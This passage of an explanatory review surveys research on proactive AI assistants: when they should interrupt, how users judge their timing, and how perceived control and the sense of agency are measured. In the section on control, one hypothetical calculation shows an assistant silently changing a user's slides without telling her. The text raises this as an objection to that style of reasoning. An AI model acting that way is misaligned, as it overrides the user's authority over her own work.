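An traces the difficulty to evaluation, saying that the field has no shared, validated outcome to train an assistant against. In mobile health, researchers can randomise whether a phone sends a prompt at a given moment and then check a near-term result that they know matters. For example, the trial in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) randomised prompts about tooth-brushing and recorded when people brushed. A general assistant has no equivalent result to learn from. If the sales manager opens a message about her charts, it may have helped her, or she may just have wanted to get rid of the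 notification.

Developers use substitutes for real users' ratings. In *ProPerSim*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on ratings from 32 simulated people, each with a personality and a daily routine that a language model had helped to write. The assistant's average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4. Three graduate students judged about 91% of the simulated ratings reasonable, which is encouraging, but a reasonable rating can still differ from the one a particular person would give at a given moment.

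How often an assistant speaks is also a poor guide to whether its behaviour is acceptable. In *HALO* (2026), human judges assessed what different models did at the same points in a task. In each of two pairs of models, one stepped in nearly 30 percentage points more often than the other. The more active model's behaviour was judged acceptable about 14 points more often in one pair and about 15 points less often in the other. The models also differed in other ways, so these results don't show how speaking more would affect any one model.

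The best data on timing come from group chats. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 people chat by text in groups of two to four to discuss a research question or plan something like a weekend trip. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have added, for instance about cheaper restaurants. In 1,091 judgments, group members marked the best point in the conversation for a message and the range within which it would have been acceptable, or said that it should not appear at all.

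Group members agreed fairly well on when a message would be acceptable, but much less on when it would be best. For 77% of the messages, there was at least one point in the chat that everyone in the group would have accepted, but they all chose the same best point for only 30%. For 54%, their best points were within two turns of one another (a turn is one person's contribution to the chat). Some disagreements were large because a message could fit in two places. For example, a suggestion about snacks made sense when food first came up and again when the group returned to it much later. People mostly kept their choices after seeing everyone else's, so there is often no single correct moment.

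Wang and colleagues then gave the messages to 15 AI models and asked them to choose when to deliver them. When the models could see the whole conversation, they picked a point that at least one person considered best 57.8% of the time and an acceptable one 92.7% of the time. When they saw the conversation one turn at a time, as a real assistant would, the figures dropped to 19.0% and 50.5%. Of these choices, 46.4% came before the message was acceptable to anyone, and only 1% came too late for everyone. Letting the models see five turns ahead raised the share of best points only to 22.4%.

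People find this hard too. Outsiders who read the conversations turn by turn chose somebody's best point 23.7% of the time, and 39.7% of their choices came too early. That is only slightly better than the average model, and the best model reached 32.8%. So part of the problem is that nobody can foresee where a conversation will go. But the models' written reasoning also shows that they estimated whether the message would help and left the option of sending it later out of the calculation. In about 93% of cases they justified speaking only by the message's relevance at that point, and they explicitly considered waiting in 0.14%.

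The participants judged the timing afterwards, with the whole conversation in view, and nobody sent the messages live, so the study can't show that a well-timed message would have improved the discussion. It also doesn't cover the effect of several interruptions in a row, which the results on errors suggest could matter. *FLUID* (2026), which concerns assistants that guide people through practical tasks, offers a way to improve the scoring. It gives each piece of help a time window, from the first sign of need until the help is no longer useful, and awards more credit for better moments within it.

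Even good timing may not please people if it makes the assistant hard to predict. In *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents*, Edwards, Doyle and colleagues (2024) showed 80 people videos of a voice assistant interrupting someone who was playing Tetris. The adaptive version waited for a quiet moment, spoke faster when the situation was urgent and varied its wording, to imitate how people interrupt each other. The static version ignored the situation and deliberately avoided quiet moments. Viewers did not rate the adaptive version's timing as better. They thought it was a poorer conversation partner and described it as less consistent and less socially appropriate.

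The adaptive assistant changed several things at once, and its curt questions may have put viewers off more than its timing did. The viewers were also watching someone else being interrupted. Still, the result supports Shneiderman's concern about predictability. An assistant that decides case by case will sometimes speak and sometimes stay silent in situations that look identical to its user, who can't see the probabilities behind the decision.

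### Control as one more cost

The calculation scores only what happens to the charts, not who decided it. If the sales manager wants them updated, updating them scores 1 whether or not she had a say. But people may value deciding for themselves, whatever the outcome. Even if someone always knew what a friend wanted to eat and could order it for her, she might still prefer to order for herself.

A defender of the rule can reply that it can count this preference as another loss. Say the sales manager loses 0.1 whenever the assistant changes her slides without asking, even if she likes the change. Acting is then worth 0.9 if she wants the update and 0.2 if she doesn't, so acting is better than asking only if the probability that she wants the update is above 83%, up from 67%. If she loses 0.2, acting is never better than asking.

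If we treat loss of control as a deduction, another deduction can outweigh it. Suppose the deduction for control stays at 0.1, but she is now concentrating so hard that the value of asking drops by a further 0.2. It falls to 0.6 or 0.5, and asking is no longer the best option at any probability. The assistant should stay silent until it is 53% sure and then change her slides without telling her, because a silent change doesn't break her concentration. A designer who gives more weight to interruptions may therefore turn offers into unrequested actions. Someone who thinks that her slides are hers to change won't agree that the assistant may stop asking because she is busy.

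She could instead treat control as a limit on what the assistant may do. She would forbid it to change her slides unasked and let it choose only between staying silent and asking her a question. While she is concentrating, it would then ask only if it was at least 56% sure. She would have to answer questions even when the assistant was almost certain to be right, but she may think the control is worth it. Horvitz's own designs allow for such limits. In his account of Lumiere he wrote that software should step forward cautiously and with users' express approval, and LookOut had a manual mode in which it acted only when clicked. It is less clear how well such limits work in practice, because people have to set them before they know which cases will arise.

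Wanting to make one's own decisions isn't a reason to want a silent assistant. If nobody tells the sales manager about the old charts, she can't decide what to do about them. A person who cares about deciding for herself might reasonably want an assistant that makes offers freely but rarely acts on its own. A single slider between "bother me more" and "bother me less" can't express that preference.

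There is a little evidence that asking for permission matters apart from timing. In *Jarvis* (2026), groups discussing research papers had a voice agent that corrected mistakes. At first it spoke without asking, and later it raised a virtual hand and waited for a participant to let it speak. The average rating for how unintrusive it was rose from 3.57 to 4.70, while ratings of its timing hardly changed. Every group had the hand-raising version second, so people may have got used to the agent. The rating also measured intrusion, and someone can find an assistant unintrusive without feeling in control of it. Researchers have to measure control separately from how much people like the help to find out whether it has a value of its own.

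## How perceived control and the sense of agency are measured

The easiest way to find out whether people feel in control is to ask them. After a task, participants rate a few statements or questions, usually from 1 to 7. In *Sense of Agency and User Experience*, Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022) had people play a game in which a spaceship shoots at passing UFOs. The players then rated how much control they had felt, and how much it had felt as though their tap or key press made the ship fire. The researchers used both ratings to measure agency, although the first is closer to perceived control.

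Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) found that work on human–computer interaction often uses "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably, and with many meanings. Some writers use these words for the experience of having caused something, and others for the influence a person actually has. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) measured agency and control separately. Participants replied to emails without AI, by prompting an AI, or by answering questions that an AI asked them. Both ratings were lowest when the AI asked the questions. Answering questions may have reduced both agency and control, but participants may also have thought that the two words meant the same thing.

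Some questionnaires use the term "sense of agency" in their questions. In the survey from *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of a proactive tool for creative work, users report whether the tool augmented, preserved or diminished their "sense of agency". People who don't know the phrase have to guess what it means, and may answer according to how much they liked the tool.

### Questions that also measure something else

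Even plain wording can mix agency with satisfaction. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* had participants rate four statements about a gripper that a robotic system helped to close on a falling object: that the gripper moved the way they wanted, that they were in control of it, that it seemed to move on its own, and that they were responsible for stopping the object. The researchers summed the scores, reversing them where necessary.

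Suppose the sales manager rated similar statements about slides that her assistant had finished overnight. If she was delighted with them, she would agree that they had turned out the way she wanted, but she might deny that she was responsible for them. A colleague who had made every slide himself and hated the result could have the same total score. The gripper study at least had separate questions about whether the help improved performance, which made it possible to check how closely the two were related.

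Knowing what will happen can also raise ratings of agency. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes an experiment in which people felt some agency over another person's movements, which they could not influence, if they had heard instructions describing them beforehand. An assistant that announces each step before taking it might similarly raise its user's ratings, even if the user has no say in the steps.

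Success at a task may also affect how much control people report. In the UFO game, people fired by pressing a button, tapping a touchpad or tapping their own forearm. They hit 96% of the targets with the button and 92% with the forearm, and they rated their degree of control about 10% higher with the button. Across the three devices, players who hit more targets also tended to report more control, though the correlation was weak (0.22). The higher ratings for the button may have been partly accurate, because it also registered quick reactions more reliably. But if success raises control ratings, an assistant may score well on control just because it does excellent work.

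A scale designed for one purpose can also give odd results when researchers use it for another. The Sense of Agency Rating Scale, which *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues* adapted for virtual reality, comes from research on hypnosis. One of its two parts measures how effortless people's actions felt, since hypnotised people may feel that their actions happen by themselves. With an assistant, actions may feel effortless just because the software saved the user some work. The name of the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024) can mislead too, because the scale measures how far a robot or other entity seems to have goals and act with purpose, not how much agency its user feels.

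Comparing conditions brings further problems. Moore warns that when participants are asked directly, they may give the answers they think the experimenter wants, which is called a demand effect. According to Wen and colleagues, people who notice that an experiment has several conditions also tend to rate them differently, even if they felt the same agency in all of them. Someone who tries an assistant that takes the initiative and then one that waits will almost certainly notice the difference. Giving each person only one of the two would help, but people use rating scales differently, so the experiment would need more participants.

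### Scales and their reliability

The best-known general questionnaire is the Sense of Agency Scale by Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017). They wrote 36 statements, gave them to 236 students in Israel and kept 13, partly on the basis of the answers. The answers to these 13 fell into two groups. One, which they named the sense of positive agency, includes "I am in full control of what I do". The other, the sense of negative agency, includes "My actions just happen without my intention". The correlation between the two was only −0.39, so they are not simple opposites, and some people agreed, or disagreed, with both kinds of statement.

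The scale is designed to measure stable beliefs that people hold about their actions in general. When 91 of the students answered again two months later, their scores on the two parts correlated at 0.78 and 0.74 with their earlier ones. Bart, Wenke and Rieger (2023), in *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale*, found only moderate stability. A score meant to stay the same for months is poorly suited to detecting the effect of ten minutes with an assistant. It can show whether people with a strong general sense of agency react differently to AI, and *Empowered or Constrained?* used it this way to study students' intentions to use AI.

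Some newer scales are specific to AI. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* introduces a four-question measure of "cognitive agency transfer", in which a person gradually lets AI decide what information is relevant, evaluate it and draw conclusions. In one question, people rate the extent to which they increasingly rely on AI to pick out the most important information for their work. This measures a habit more than a feeling, and people may not notice they have it.

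Chen, Slade and colleagues (2026, *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*) developed separate scales for loss of autonomy and loss of personal control. They then surveyed people about autonomous shopping, which they regard as a task people find meaningful, and autonomous driving, which people do mainly to get somewhere. Loss of autonomy mattered more for shopping, and loss of personal control for driving. A questionnaire with a single question about control could therefore miss what bothers people about a particular assistant.

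Authors usually report a scale's reliability as a number between 0 and 1, most often Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how closely the answers to its questions go together. In its simplest form, for k questions with an average correlation of r between them, it is

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The measure of cognitive agency transfer has four questions and an alpha of 0.77, which corresponds to an average correlation between questions of about 0.46. Adding four more questions of the same kind would raise alpha to 0.87 without covering anything new. Alpha can't show that the questions are about agency, since four ways of asking whether somebody enjoyed using an assistant would probably also have an excellent alpha.

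### Measuring the feeling through time

Questionnaires capture people's judgement of agency but not the immediate feeling of it, which they barely notice while they act. Researchers measure that feeling indirectly through intentional binding, a method that goes back to experiments the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and his colleagues published in 2002. When people press a button and hear a beep a moment later, they tend to judge the press as later than it was and the beep as earlier, so the gap between them seems shorter. If something else moves the finger, such as magnetic stimulation of the brain or a string tied to it, the gap tends to seem longer than it was.

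Haggard's team measured this with the Libet clock, a small clock face on a screen whose single hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. The procedure has four parts, each with dozens of repetitions:

1. The participant presses a button whenever they like, nothing follows, and they report where the hand was when they pressed.
2. They press, a beep follows after a quarter of a second, and they again report the time of the press.
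3. They do nothing, the computer beeps at random, and they report the time of the beep.
4. They press, the beep follows, and they report the time of the beep.

The difference between parts 1 and 2 shows how far the perceived time of the press shifted towards the beep, and the difference between parts 3 and 4 shows how far the perceived time of the beep shifted towards the press. In one experiment with 18 people, the press seemed 7 milliseconds (ms) later and the beep 36 ms earlier. Total binding was therefore 43 ms, so a gap of 250 ms seemed like about 207 ms.

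The clock takes a lot of time and attention, and people can't watch it while doing something else on the screen. Many researchers therefore use interval estimation, in which participants guess how long the gap was. Suppose the true gap is 600 ms, and people judge it to be 480 ms on average after a voluntary action and 590 ms after an involuntary movement. Binding is the difference between the two estimates, 590 − 480 = 110 ms. The involuntary condition is needed because people also misjudge short times when they haven't acted voluntarily, which accounts for 10 ms of the 120 ms error in this example.

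### When the computer helps

The 43 ms figure comes from *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, in which Coyle, Moore and colleagues introduced these methods to human–computer interaction in 2012. Their other experiment tested how much help people can get before they feel less agency. Twenty-four people used a mouse to hit whichever of two on-screen targets they liked. A beep followed after 150, 400 or 700 ms, and they estimated the delay. Each person did 36 trials at each of four levels of help. The help made the pointer drift towards the nearest target as if the target had gravity. At the mild and medium levels, this happened only while the hand was moving. At the high level, the pointer flew to the target even if the hand stopped.

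| Help from the computer | Average error in the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

A negative error means that the gap seemed shorter than it was, which Coyle and colleagues took as a sign of more agency. Mild help made no detectable difference to agency, medium help clearly reduced it, and high help was no worse than medium, although they had expected a steady decline. Participants' comments suggest that they had noticed even the mild help, so it seems they could know the computer was helping and still feel that they had hit the target themselves.

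The drop of 26 ms is small compared with the variation between people, whose average errors had a standard deviation of 70 to 86 ms, and the overall test across the four levels barely reached statistical significance. The computer almost always identified the target the person wanted, and the person always made the first move. The experiment is therefore good evidence that help can reduce the feeling of agency even when it doesn't get in the way of what people want to do, but weaker evidence for a definite tipping point.

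*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) reports the flight-simulator experiment that Moore cites. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, followed a plane on a screen and changed its course when another plane got in its way. At the lowest of four levels of automation, participants chose the new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second level, the system chose the heading. At the third, it also set the wheel, so participants only pressed the button. At the highest, the system did everything while participants watched.

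A message reporting whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the button press, and participants estimated the delay. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The estimated delay grew longer and the rating fell with each increase in automation. Participants pressed the same button at the three lower levels, so the differences in their estimates between those levels must have come from how much they had decided and done beforehand. However, the level of automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay, and Berberian and colleagues had no firm explanation for this.

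At all four levels, the system detected the other aircraft and drew a red circle around it. The system therefore always spoke first, but people's sense of agency still varied a good deal and was higher when the decision was left to them. The experiment had no condition in which people had to find the conflict themselves, so it can't show whether the alert itself reduced agency. At the third level, people only had to press a button, which looks very much like approving an assistant's offer, and they felt less agency than when they set the heading themselves.

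### When the user gives the instruction

People usually deal with an assistant by telling it what to do. Psychologists had already studied pairs of people in which one person's action prompts the other's. In an experiment by Pfister and colleagues, a leader pressed a button and a follower responded by pressing another, which produced a further effect. The leader showed binding for the follower's press, but neither showed it for the final effect. In experiments by Obhi and Hall, two people who produced a tone together both showed binding. When one partner was a computer, the human showed no binding, but still claimed to have caused the tone if told that they had.

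Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, put a computer in the follower's role. Their first experiment ran online, with 35 people in the final analysis. A key press caused a beep, a synthetic voice responded to the beep with a direction, such as "left", and a square moved that way. In the specific condition, people chose the direction with an arrow key. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random.

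The gap between the key press and the beep seemed shorter than it was, as usual. The gap between the voice and the movement seemed longer than it was, which Didion and colleagues interpret as a lack of agency over the movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to how long either gap seemed. But participants had no reason to care where the square went, and the beep added a step between the instruction and the response.

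The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, removed the beep and turned the task into a game in which a ghost moved left or right and won or lost ten points. People who could choose the direction went for the points in 99% of trials, so they were clearly trying. People judged the gap between their key press and the computer's voice to be about 42 ms shorter than it was. They judged the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement to be about 31 ms longer than it was, but this error was not significantly different from zero. Again, it made no difference whether they had chosen the direction.

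The ratings were quite different. Participants occasionally rated how far they had caused the ghost to move, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). People who had chosen the direction mostly claimed to have caused the movement, while people who had pressed the space bar mostly didn't, even when they had won points. The ratings therefore weren't just a measure of how pleased participants were.

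Didion and colleagues conclude that people have no unreflective feeling of agency over the final result of an instruction, but judge that they caused it when the result is meaningful and their instruction was specific. The second experiment supports the role of specific instructions well. The role of meaning is less certain, because participants gave no ratings in the first experiment and every movement in the second won or lost points.

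"No feeling" may also be too strong. The researchers first adjusted the errors for the length of the gap, using a calculation that makes errors average about zero over the whole experiment. This means that if one gap comes out shorter than average, the other has to come out longer. Neither experiment included a condition in which the computer acted without an instruction, so nobody knows how long the last gap would have seemed in that case. The results do show that people felt less agency over the outcome than over the computer's immediate response.

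These participants started every trial, and in the specific condition they decided exactly what would happen, yet their immediate feeling of agency didn't reflect it. This still counts against the view that people feel in charge as long as they make the first move. The form of the instruction may matter too. In *Empirical evidence for a diminished sense of agency in speech interfaces*, Limerick, Moore and Coyle (2015) found less agency with voice commands than with a keyboard. Didion and colleagues suggest that designers who want people to take responsibility for their instructions should add deliberate "friction" to make them stop and think. An assistant that asks before it sends an email already does this, although a user who approves twenty emails in a row may not think about any of them.

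### Intention or causation?

All these conclusions assume that binding measures agency, which psychologists dispute. Supporters point out that the effect appears when people act voluntarily and disappears or reverses when something else moves their finger. But a person who presses a button deliberately can also predict the press and connect it with the beep, so the effect might come from seeing the two events as cause and effect, regardless of who intended them.

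Good evidence supports this alternative. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) cites a virtual reality experiment in which people only watched a simulated copy of their own arm press a key, and the time between the press and the tone still seemed shorter. Other studies it cites found that binding grows with the probability that one event causes the other.

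In their own experiment, 46 students held motorised arms that controlled a pointer and pressed virtual buttons that caused a tone. They did this alone, with another student who shared control of the pointer, or with a computer that chose a button and pulled their hand towards it. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated their agency at an average of 2.6 alone, 0.2 with another student and −2.2 with the computer. Binding hardly changed, even when the students knew that the computer had pressed the button. The gap between the press and the tone averaged 500 ms, and the students' estimates of it averaged about 495 ms alone and 488 ms with the computer.

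Binding was still related to intention in this experiment. When two students shared the pointer, those who felt they had pressed the button intentionally gave shorter estimates, relative to their own when alone, than those who didn't. Woolford and Suzuki think binding reflects how well people can predict the result of their movement, which is usually easier for whoever is leading. On that view, intention matters because it helps people predict it. This would also fit Berberian's results, since people who choose a heading themselves probably have a better idea of what will follow. An assistant that responded quickly and predictably might then produce strong binding even if it made all the important decisions.

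Berberian's experiment is weak evidence that binding and ratings measure the same thing. The average correlation between a person's delay estimates and agency ratings was −0.84, so shorter estimates went with higher ratings. But each person's correlation came from only four pairs of numbers, one for each level of automation. Automation pushed the two measures steadily in opposite directions, which would produce a strong negative correlation even if they had nothing else in common.

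Other studies found a weak link or none. Bergström and colleagues cite several that found no correlation, including one by Dewey and Knoblich. That study also found no correlation between binding and another indirect measure, the tendency to perceive the effects of one's own actions as less intense. Bergström and colleagues' own results were mixed. Binding was about 96 ms when people tapped their forearm, 54 ms with the button and 41 ms with the touchpad. In the UFO game, players also reported more control with the forearm than with the touchpad, consistent with the binding results. But they reported at least as much control with the button as with the forearm, perhaps because they hit more targets with the button.

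A disagreement between the two measures therefore doesn't prove that one of them is wrong. The feeling and the judgement of agency may differ, as Didion and colleagues believe, or binding may mostly measure something else. For now, binding alone is weak evidence for a claim about agency, and a questionnaire is weak evidence for a claim about immediate feelings.

### Measuring a conversation

Binding suits actions whose effect follows within a second or two. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, point out that it may not be the best measure for much longer intervals. When the sales manager spends ten minutes discussing her presentation with an assistant, it isn't clear which action and effect a researcher would time. She types several answers, changes her mind about the title, and gets a new draft after half a minute. A researcher could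 time the gap between her pressing "send" and the confirmation, but that would measure her agency over sending the file, not over its contents.

Repetition is another obstacle. The Libet clock often takes over 20 minutes per condition, and people who had the same conversation forty times would get bored or learn what comes next. Brain recordings would avoid interrupting people with questions, and Wen and colleagues describe promising signals, such as a weakening of certain brain rhythms when people feel in control of a movement. But other mental processes affect the same signals, so researchers can't infer agency from them alone.

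That leaves ratings as the main tool for studying a conversation, and their wording matters more than their number. A researcher could replace a single question about control with separate ratings of whether the sales manager chose the topics, could have changed the draft, understood why it looked as it did, felt that she had written it and liked it. People who report more agency when an AI leads, as in the experiment with vague intent, might just have understood better what was going on, and separate ratings could reveal that. It is best to ask soon after the conversation, because questions during it would interrupt it.

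Another method is to have people think aloud while they work. *The human-AI agency rubric*, a guide for assessing how students use AI throughout a task, took its indicators of agency from recordings of trainee teachers and their instructors thinking aloud. This method can reveal that somebody accepted a suggestion without considering it, which they might not remember later. But it may also make people more reflective than usual, which would change what the researcher wants to observe. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of research on robots, calls for standard questionnaires and for longer studies outside the laboratory. Both would also help research on assistants. Longer studies would help because people who feel in charge on the first day may feel differently after a month of morning messages.

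Logs of what people and software did can fill some of the gaps. Woolford and Suzuki recorded the position of both students' hands 500 times a second, which showed who first moved clearly towards the button the pair eventually pressed. The students had no instructions about who should lead, but in 17 of 22 pairs one partner led more often than chance would explain. In 15 pairs only one partner reported a strong sense of agency, and in at least 12 of these it was the one who had led, so the ratings had some basis in what had happened.

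An assistant's logs could similarly show who raised each topic, how many suggestions the user accepted unchanged, what they rewrote, and how often they undid something. Such records don't depend on memory or on anyone's understanding of the word "agency". They also reveal mismatches between ratings and behaviour, such as when people report full control but accept every draft within two seconds.

A log doesn't record what people wanted, though. If the sales manager accepts all twelve slides without a change, they may be exactly what she had in mind, or she may be too tired to edit them. To find out how much her wishes shaped the slides, a researcher would have to measure actual agency, for instance by giving people different goals and checking whether their slides differ accordingly.

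## Do people accept assistants that speak first?

Acceptance looks easier to measure than agency because researchers can count how often people take the assistant's help, but the result depends on when they measure it. A person may dislike the idea of an assistant that speaks first, enjoy using one for half an hour in a laboratory, and mute it three weeks later.

People's stated preferences can differ from their behavior, even within one experiment. *Proactive behavior in voice assistants* (Bérubé, Nißen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by Wei and colleagues in which a smart speaker asked people questions at home. Before each question, it either played a short chime or asked, "Hey, are you available?" People responded more often to the chime but said they preferred being asked.

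Most people who try a proactive assistant briefly seem to like it, as long as it offers something specific and doesn't speak too often. People are more guarded when they only imagine using one. Researchers know very little about whether people still want such an assistant after a few months.

### What people expect

Meurisch, Mihale-Wilson and colleagues published *Exploring User Expectations of Proactive AI Systems* in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. They collected 3,168 responses from 272 people, about twelve each. Software tracked the participants and sent them questions when their situation called for it, so they answered during their daily lives. The questions covered several uses and several levels of proactivity. In this kind of research, the levels usually range from assistants that only respond to requests, through those that offer help, to those that act without being asked.

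Meurisch and colleagues found that expectations depended on the person and the context, and they hoped designers would use such data to choose each user's starting settings. That may still be a good idea, but the answers are dated, because someone picturing a digital assistant in 2020 probably thought of Siri or Alexa. Their opinion of an assistant that might remind them to leave for the airport is a poor guide to what they would think of one that rebuilds a presentation for investors overnight.

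People rarely imagine an assistant that speaks first. In one of the 21 experiments that Bérubé and colleagues reviewed, Völkel and colleagues asked people to write conversations with their ideal voice assistant in nine everyday situations. The assistant started only 8.1% of the conversations. The share was 27.3% when the user was playing loud music next door to people sensitive to noise, and 12.7% when the user had an important meeting the next morning and no alarm set. The participants knew assistants that wait, so the low figure may reflect what they were used to more than any objection to assistants that speak first. When Schmidt and Braunger described such assistants to people, for example one that suggests a parking space to a driver who can't find one, people mostly preferred them to assistants that wait.

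People are warier at home than in those car scenes. Mennicken and colleagues had participants act out six scenes in a mock-up of a smart home, and most preferred the less proactive of two assistants. They called the more proactive one "patronizing" and compared it to a stranger living in their home. Privacy was their main worry. Marques and colleagues found that people wanted a television assistant to speak first in three situations, such as offering to resume an unfinished programme, and to wait in three others, such as recommending a repair service for the set.

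Bérubé and colleagues conclude that speaking first has a clear benefit only in emergencies and matters of safety, and that the findings are mixed everywhere else. In one of the studies behind this conclusion, Zargham and colleagues had people rank nine illustrated scenes. They ranked an assistant that detected a fire and called the fire brigade as the most useful and least intrusive, and one that stepped into an argument between people as the most intrusive. But an emergency justifies an interruption only if the interruption is about the emergency. When Mathis and colleagues had an assistant bring up unrelated matters during a simulated automated drive, most traffic situations made no difference to whether people found the moment suitable, but they objected when an emergency vehicle was approaching.

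Some people want unprompted help with dull routines. Before building Sensible Agent, the team at Google Research asked 12 colleagues when they would want such an assistant to act. Many described everyday tasks they were tired of requesting. One, who regularly plays music on the bus, wanted the assistant to learn this habit and suggest music as soon as they boarded. If people welcome help with routines, an assistant will have far more chances to be useful than if they want it only in emergencies, which are rare.

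### Short trials

People who have used a proactive assistant tend to judge it more favorably. In a test of Sensible Agent, 10 people wore a headset that showed them everyday scenes. The assistant suggested something that suited the scene, and they could respond with a nod or a hand gesture, for example. They found this took less effort than asking aloud for what they wanted, and they preferred it. But the two versions differed in how people responded as well as in who spoke first, so a reactive assistant that people could summon with a nod might have done just as well.

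A similar doubt applies to *Was that successful?* (Kraus, Schiller and colleagues, 2020), in which people built a wooden key rack with instructions from an assistant called Robert. Each person used either a reactive version, which answered questions, or a proactive one. The proactive version also started short conversations after important steps about how things were going, and it tracked the movements of an electric screwdriver so that it could step in before a task went wrong. People trusted the proactive version significantly more, perhaps because it spoke first, or perhaps because it kept track of how their work was going.

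An assistant can also be too quiet. In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, a 2025 paper, participants compared AI conversation partners that differed in how readily they joined in. Seven people rated the most reserved one worst and only two rated it best. They found it too passive because it contributed little unless someone addressed it. This is a fair complaint about a conversation partner, but it wouldn't apply to a tool such as a spreadsheet.

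Trials in programming have been more detailed, partly because the assistant has access to the work on the screen and automatic tests can measure how much of it is correct. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, recruited 65 students. Each spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, which placed short suggestions in the chat panel. The first version waited at least 20 seconds between batches of three suggestions. The second did the same but could also preview how a suggestion would change the student's code. The third waited only 5 seconds and gave five suggestions at a time.

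| Version | Gain in tests passed over the ordinary chatbot | Share of students who preferred it to the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

The frequent version helped students about as much as the one with the preview, but far fewer of them wanted it. Students called it distracting and annoying.

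The proactive assistants in this experiment could see the students' code, but the ordinary chatbot could not, and one student called it "pretty useless" for this reason. Some of the advantage, and possibly most of it, may therefore come from access to the code and not from speaking first. A fairer comparison would be with an assistant that reads the code but waits to be asked, as many programming tools now do. However, students also said that some suggestions concerned things they hadn't considered and "didn't know to ask for", much as Kaur, Lyu and Shah would predict. That benefit would be hard for an assistant that waits to provide.

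*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compares three programming assistants that used the same model and the same basic instructions. Eighteen computer-science students each wrote three small programs, with a different assistant for each. One assistant only responded when prompted. The other two could also send messages or write code into the student's file without asking. One of these, Codellaborator, had a visible cursor and a small bubble that showed what it was doing.

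Students were not detectably faster when the assistant spoke first. They finished the programs in about 17 minutes on average with any of the assistants, although a sample of 18 could easily miss a moderate difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the disruption at 1.6 for the assistant that waited, 3.8 for Codellaborator and 4.6 for the version without the cursor. The difference between the last two ratings may be due to chance.

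The same students took up 53% of the 398 interventions they hadn't asked for, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They received about eleven interventions per program, or one every minute and a half, and one or two of those eleven disrupted their concentration. Evidently people quite often accept help and still resent the interruption, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that they are content.

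Some of the students' unease was about control. Six worried about relying on the assistant too much and losing control, and one described "fighting against the AI" over how to plan the program. Another felt less ownership the more the assistant did without being asked. Four students said they could still steer the assistant, including one of the six and the one who felt less ownership. Another of the four was "extremely uncomfortable" with such automation because the code no longer felt like the student's own, but later said, "I would love to have one of these in my home".

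Professional programmers doing their own work were about as receptive. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) tested ProAIDE, a feature that offered to improve the quality of people's code. They added it to a programming tool made by JetBrains, where two of them work. Fifteen developers used it over five working days, and the logs contain 229 offers. Each offer appeared as a small notice that developers could open, dismiss or ignore, and they opened just under half. Two thirds of the developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks more quickly, but only 27% called them reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. Many seem to have found the suggestions worth considering despite doubting their reliability.

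Both teams also measured how long people took to deal with the AI's output. The students needed about 19 seconds per exchange with the proactive assistants and 35 with the one that waited. The developers needed 45 seconds for suggestions that ProAIDE started and 101 for ones they requested. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to absorb. That may be right, but people may also save their harder problems for when they ask for help, or read less carefully when they didn't ask. One student said the generated code "looks very convincing", and several admitted that they didn't fully understand what they had accepted.

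### The right moment and the right offer

In the two programming studies, whether people engaged with an intervention also depended a lot on what they had just done. The figures below give the share of interventions they engaged with. Students counted as engaging if they used the help or replied to it, while developers only had to open the notice, so the percentages can be compared within each study but not between them.

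| What the programmer had just done | Engaged | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted or changed several lines | 73% | *Assistance or Disruption?* |
| Written a comment in the code | 69% | *Assistance or Disruption?* |
| Run the program | 67% | *Assistance or Disruption?* |
| Committed a finished set of changes to the project | 52% | Kuo and colleagues |
| Given the AI an ambiguous instruction | 46% | Kuo and colleagues |
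| Rejected an edit that the AI had made | 31% | Kuo and colleagues |

Committing changes and running a program both end a piece of work, so they are good moments for an assistant to speak, judging by Bailey and Konstan's results. The worst moment in the table is just after a developer has rejected the AI's edit. Developers dismissed 62% of those offers outright, and one said they felt like advertising. Another offer right after a refusal can seem pushy, even if it makes sense to the designer because a rejected edit suggests that the person still needs something.

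A comment in the code was a risky signal despite its 69%. Some students write comments as instructions for the AI and were pleased when it responded, but others write notes to themselves and found the response distracting. An average over both groups looks excellent and hides the second group's annoyance.

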